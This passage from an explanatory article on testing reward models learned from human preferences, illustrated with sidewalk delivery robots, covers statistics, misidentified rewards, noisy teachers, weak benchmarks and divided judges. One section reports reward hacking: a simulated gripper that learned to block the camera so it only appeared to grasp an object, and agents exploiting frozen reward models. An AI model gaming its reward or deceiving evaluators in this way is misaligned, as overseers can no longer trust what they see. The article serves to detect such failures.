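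The plot should include behaviour from the newest policy, because a fixed dataset can't reveal errors in situations that only that policy reaches. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) does correlate learned and true rewards over every step of a fixed dataset, but this is reasonable there because the raters' instructions closely matched the true reward.

Next, new judges evaluate the agent, ideally people who gave no training feedback and don't know which agent they are watching. For the 2022 Minecraft competition, Milani and colleagues asked judges to explain each choice and used the explanations to filter out low-quality answers. Judges had called 80% of matches a draw the year before, and far fewer in 2022, though the organisers had also switched from contractors to online crowd workers.

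It helps to show judges complete runs from the same starting point. Knox and colleagues point out that for such runs, if actions have predictable results, the summed-reward and regret models predict the same choice, so the test doesn't depend on which model describes the judges better.

Finally, the agent needs testing in places it hasn't seen. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid tasks that change between training and testing. In one task, the goal was usually in the same cell during training but could be elsewhere in the test. They also describe the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right. Agents trained there with a correct reward learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, so this test would be necessary even with a perfect reward model.

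Small changes in what the agent sees can also hurt its performance. Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that when the black patch over the score was slightly misaligned between the demonstrations and the agent's own frames, scores dropped to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. A sidewalk robot might react just as badly to a camera remounted at a different angle.

### How little twenty trials prove

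Suppose a robot passes a pushchair politely in 12 of 20 trials before preference training and in 15 of 20 afterwards. The rise from 60% to 75% could be due to chance, since two equally good policies would differ by three or more successes in about 40% of such tests. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result, is about 39–78% for the old policy and 53–89% for the new one. Engineers would need about 150 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 75%.

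Running both policies from the same starting points reduces the effect of luck, because an unusually busy corner then affects both. Only the starting points where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If there are three of these and the new policy succeeds in all three, the evidence in its favor is still weak, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

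More trials of one policy also don't show what would happen if the engineers repeated the training. On Chen and colleagues' lava-crossing task, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Some runs learned the intended goal and others learned a false one, so an engineer who tested a single policy a hundred times could have concluded either that the method worked or that it was useless.

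Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained each agent ten times in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, and averaged the middle half of the results. This prevents one lucky run from deciding a comparison. But it also discards the worst quarter of the runs, which are the ones to examine first for a robot that moves among pedestrians.

### Takeovers, ratings and standard encounters

Robot developers often report the intervention rate, the number of takeovers per kilometre or per hour. It is easy to collect because the software logs takeovers anyway. A 40% reduction, like the one He and colleagues report for their sidewalk robot, would be convincing if takeovers fell from 100 to 60 over the same distance, but weak evidence if they fell from 10 to 6. With counts that low, two equally good policies would differ by four or more takeovers nearly 40% of the time.

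The takeover rate also depends on the operator and the route. An operator who trusts the robot takes over later, and there are fewer takeovers on a quiet street however the robot drives. Engineers comparing two policies can reduce these effects by having each operator supervise both on the same route, in random order and without being told which is which. The rate will still miss close passes that annoy a pedestrian but don't make the operator take over.

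Some qualities of social navigation can only be measured by asking pedestrians. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* combines a questionnaire with a set of standard encounters, so that different robots face the same situations. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* adds advice on choosing metrics, scenarios, simulators and datasets. Staged encounters make results comparable, but volunteers probably watch a robot more closely than commuters do, so trials on ordinary streets are still necessary. The number of raters matters more than the number of ratings. Someone who dislikes robots will rate every encounter lower, so twenty ratings each from five people are much weaker evidence than one each from a hundred.

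### Behaviour that only looks right

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated gripper trained from human comparisons to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators were watching video from one angle, where a gripper in front of an object looks much like a gripper around it. They preferred clips of this behavior, so the reward model gave it high scores and reinforcement learning made it more frequent.

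OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but the lines don't rule out other illusions. A second camera or a touch sensor would be a stronger check, because an illusion would then have to work from two angles or produce the right pressure.

More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because the judges themselves were mistaken. Online feedback helps with a different kind of reward hacking, in which people can see that the behaviour is bad but the reward model hasn't learned this yet. This kind can be detected when the learned reward rises while an independent measure falls, as happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained new Atari agents on frozen reward models. In the gripper's case, the learned reward would have agreed with the judges' ratings, so plotting one against the other would not have revealed the failure.

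### Right answers from the wrong feature

A reward model can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still produce a useless policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A synthetic teacher compared every pair among 324 runs, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. The researchers tested each reward model on pairs from 60 other runs.

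| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The correct reward, −|d|, equals −d as long as the spoon stays in front. But when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10, while −d is +10. The reward model learned something like −d, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

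Tien and colleagues found the source of the failure by scoring a good policy with the learned reward. This policy, trained on the true reward, fed the person properly but scored only 124, while the policy that moved the spoon behind the head scored 277. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the reward model was at fault. On a simulated running robot with the largest dataset, however, the good policy scored 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191, so training had failed to find behaviour that the reward model rated much higher. Engineers with no true reward can do a similar check by scoring a careful operator's drive with the reward model. If the robot's rude run scores higher than that drive, more reinforcement learning won't help.

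A saliency map shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly, which can then help identify the feature responsible for the failure. In the reaching task, the learned reward rose slightly with the arm's rotation speed, so the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast.

Changing the reward model's inputs helped on some tasks. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but not feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant input. Letting the reward model observe the food raised the success rate at feeding from 4% to 97%. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Missing information seems to cause similar trouble on real robots, since HALO's robot turned back into obstacles that had left the camera's view. Scratching improved drastically once the reward model received a signal that a scratch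 had taken place, but somebody has to program such a signal.

Tien and colleagues tried two more general remedies, and both failed. They first penalised the policy when a fixed classifier detected that it was moving away from the behaviour in the training data, but the results got worse because the policy exploited the classifier's errors too. They also collected new comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour for 50 rounds, and performance stayed poor. This second result conflicts with the Atari results, where online feedback removed most exploits. Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary, but it is a good reason not to assume that new comparisons will fix every reward model.

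Chen and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by choosing more carefully which runs to ask a person about. In some of their tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. If every recorded run goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Their method picks the run whose position in a ranking would be most informative and asks the person to place it among all the earlier runs. With the same number of questions, the average return on the lava task rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the spread between training runs shrank from 12.8 to 2.0. Two of the six tasks showed little or no gain, and Chen and colleagues call their statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The method may also be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace a run relative to many others.

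Both studies used simulations and synthetic answers. The Xbox study by Jelley and colleagues found signs of the same fault in a commercial game, where some reward models seemed to score runs based on where they started.

### Teachers that never make mistakes

Synthetic teachers usually give perfect answers, so a method that works with them may fail with people. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues built teachers with specific weaknesses. Their general formula for the probability of preferring clip A is

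P(A ≻ B) = σ( β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ [r_A(t) − r_B(t)] ),

where r_A(t) and r_B(t) are the true rewards at step t and H is the length of the clips. A very large β gives a perfectly consistent teacher, while β = 1 gives one who often errs when the clips are close. With γ below 1, the teacher pays more attention to the end of the clip. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps before the end counts only 35% as much as one at the end. Other teachers reverse 10% of their answers, skip pairs in which both clips are bad, or call similar clips equal.

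On two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE and a modernised version of the 2017 method often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers. Teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties did not cause this harm. On the four-legged robot, these teachers were even more useful than the one that always chose a winner, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates a trivial difference. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly less certain answers, did not protect against the teacher's mistakes.

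Held-out accuracy may not reveal the harm that labelling errors do to a policy. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, an inconsistent teacher mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. The resulting reward model predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on error-free labels, but the policy trained with it performed far worse.

Lee and colleagues gave each simulated teacher only one weakness at a time, and their agents received exact positions instead of camera images. Later work, such as Li and colleagues' tests with errors that depend on what the clips show, suggests that the teachers' mistakes were too simple. Simulated mistakes are still a useful first test, though they don't replace a trial with people. A method that fails when a program reverses one answer in ten is unlikely to work with a tired operator.

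### Benchmarks that a constant reward can pass

On some offline reinforcement learning datasets, a policy can score well even if its reward model has learned nothing, so a high score there doesn't show that a new reward model works. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with zero or with the dataset's average. On one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the policy trained on the true reward scored 1,046, while the one trained on the constant average scored 1,127.

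The algorithm behind these figures, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and the algorithm becomes plain behavioural cloning, which performs well when the recordings are good.

Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies can perform well on many benchmark datasets even when trained with the sign of every reward reversed. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that the recordings don't cover, so the policy learns to stay over the long term in situations that they do cover. If most recorded robots drove safely, the policy learns to drive safely too. This is good for a delivery robot, but it makes the dataset nearly useless for comparing reward models.

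To address this, Shin and colleagues kept only datasets on which training with an uninformative reward lost about 20% or more of the possible improvement. Five of the 17 qualified. In one maze, agents trained with the true reward scored 135, while those trained with uninformative rewards scored at most 35. The suitable datasets mostly contained random movements or trips to many different goals, so imitation alone didn't solve the task. The 20% threshold is arbitrary and the scores are averages of only three training runs, but the check is simple.

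Other researchers have adopted this check. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests every dataset with zero, random and negated rewards before using it, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs its main experiments on datasets that pass. Simulated hopping is still used, for instance in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*. That paper measures the correlation between learned and true rewards, which avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a policy. Policy scores on such datasets are hard to interpret unless the score for a zero reward is also reported.

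The same check works on a real robot and requires training one extra policy on a constant reward. The HALO trials come close to this, since they compared the learned reward with a hand-written one under the same learning algorithm. The gap between the two was large enough to show that the choice of reward mattered on that robot.

### Judges who disagree

Suppose 60% of pedestrians in one city always want a delivery robot to wait for them, while the other 40% always want it to drive past. In another city, everyone is undecided and prefers waiting 60% of the time. If engineers pool the answers within each city, they get the same reward model for both, with waiting scored 0.41 higher than driving past. But a robot that always waits annoys the same 40% of people every day in the first city and hardly bothers anyone in the second.

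When people split 60/40 on a question, engineers can ask each person again to learn whether people disagree with each other or answer inconsistently. If each person has a fixed opinion, everyone repeats their first answer. If each person instead picks one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, only 52% repeat it (0.6² + 0.4²). This works only if the software records who gave each answer. An average rating can also hide disagreement, since 3 out of 5 can mean that everybody chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

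Pooling people's answers is harmless when they share a goal. In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people taught an agent to reach the same location in a maze, so averaging their answers didn't hide any disagreement. The reward model trained on everyone's answers did better than most of those trained on one person's. Shin and colleagues suspect that this was because the larger pool offered more useful questions, as each person had answered only 100.

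When people's preferences differ, engineers can fit a separate reward model for each person or group, but each model then has fewer answers to learn from. An adjustable policy like the one from Naver Labs needs less data, since people only have to choose a few settings. Neither approach tells engineers how a robot should behave on a public sidewalk, where it meets people with different preferences within a minute and can't ask them first.

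### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rises while an independent measure falls | Reward hacking, often with a frozen reward model | Have people compare clips of the newest behaviour |
| Judges approve, but a sensor disagrees | The camera view misleads the judges | Add a second view or a touch sensor |
| Accurate on new comparisons, but the policy fails and outscores a good run on the learned reward | The reward model uses the wrong feature or lacks one | Make a saliency map; remove or add inputs |
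| The policy fails and scores below a good run on the learned reward | Reinforcement learning fell short | Look for starting points that never earn reward, as with the right-hand jump pad |
| The agent avoids losing but never tries to win, as in the endless Pong rallies | Comparisons stopped too early | Compare stalling with a winning clip |
| Mistakes multiply as a run goes on | Compounding error in an imitated policy | Start trials from slightly wrong positions |
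| Works in familiar places only | The agent learned a shortcut | Move the goal; change the street or the camera angle |
| Works with a synthetic teacher but not with people | Human errors, or people who judge something else | Repeat questions; simulate several kinds of mistake |
| Every reward model scores well | The benchmark is too easy | Train with zero, random and negated rewards |
| Average ratings are fair, but complaints persist | The judges are divided | Ask each person twice; report the spread |
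| A new policy wins by a few trials | Luck | Calculate intervals; repeat the training |
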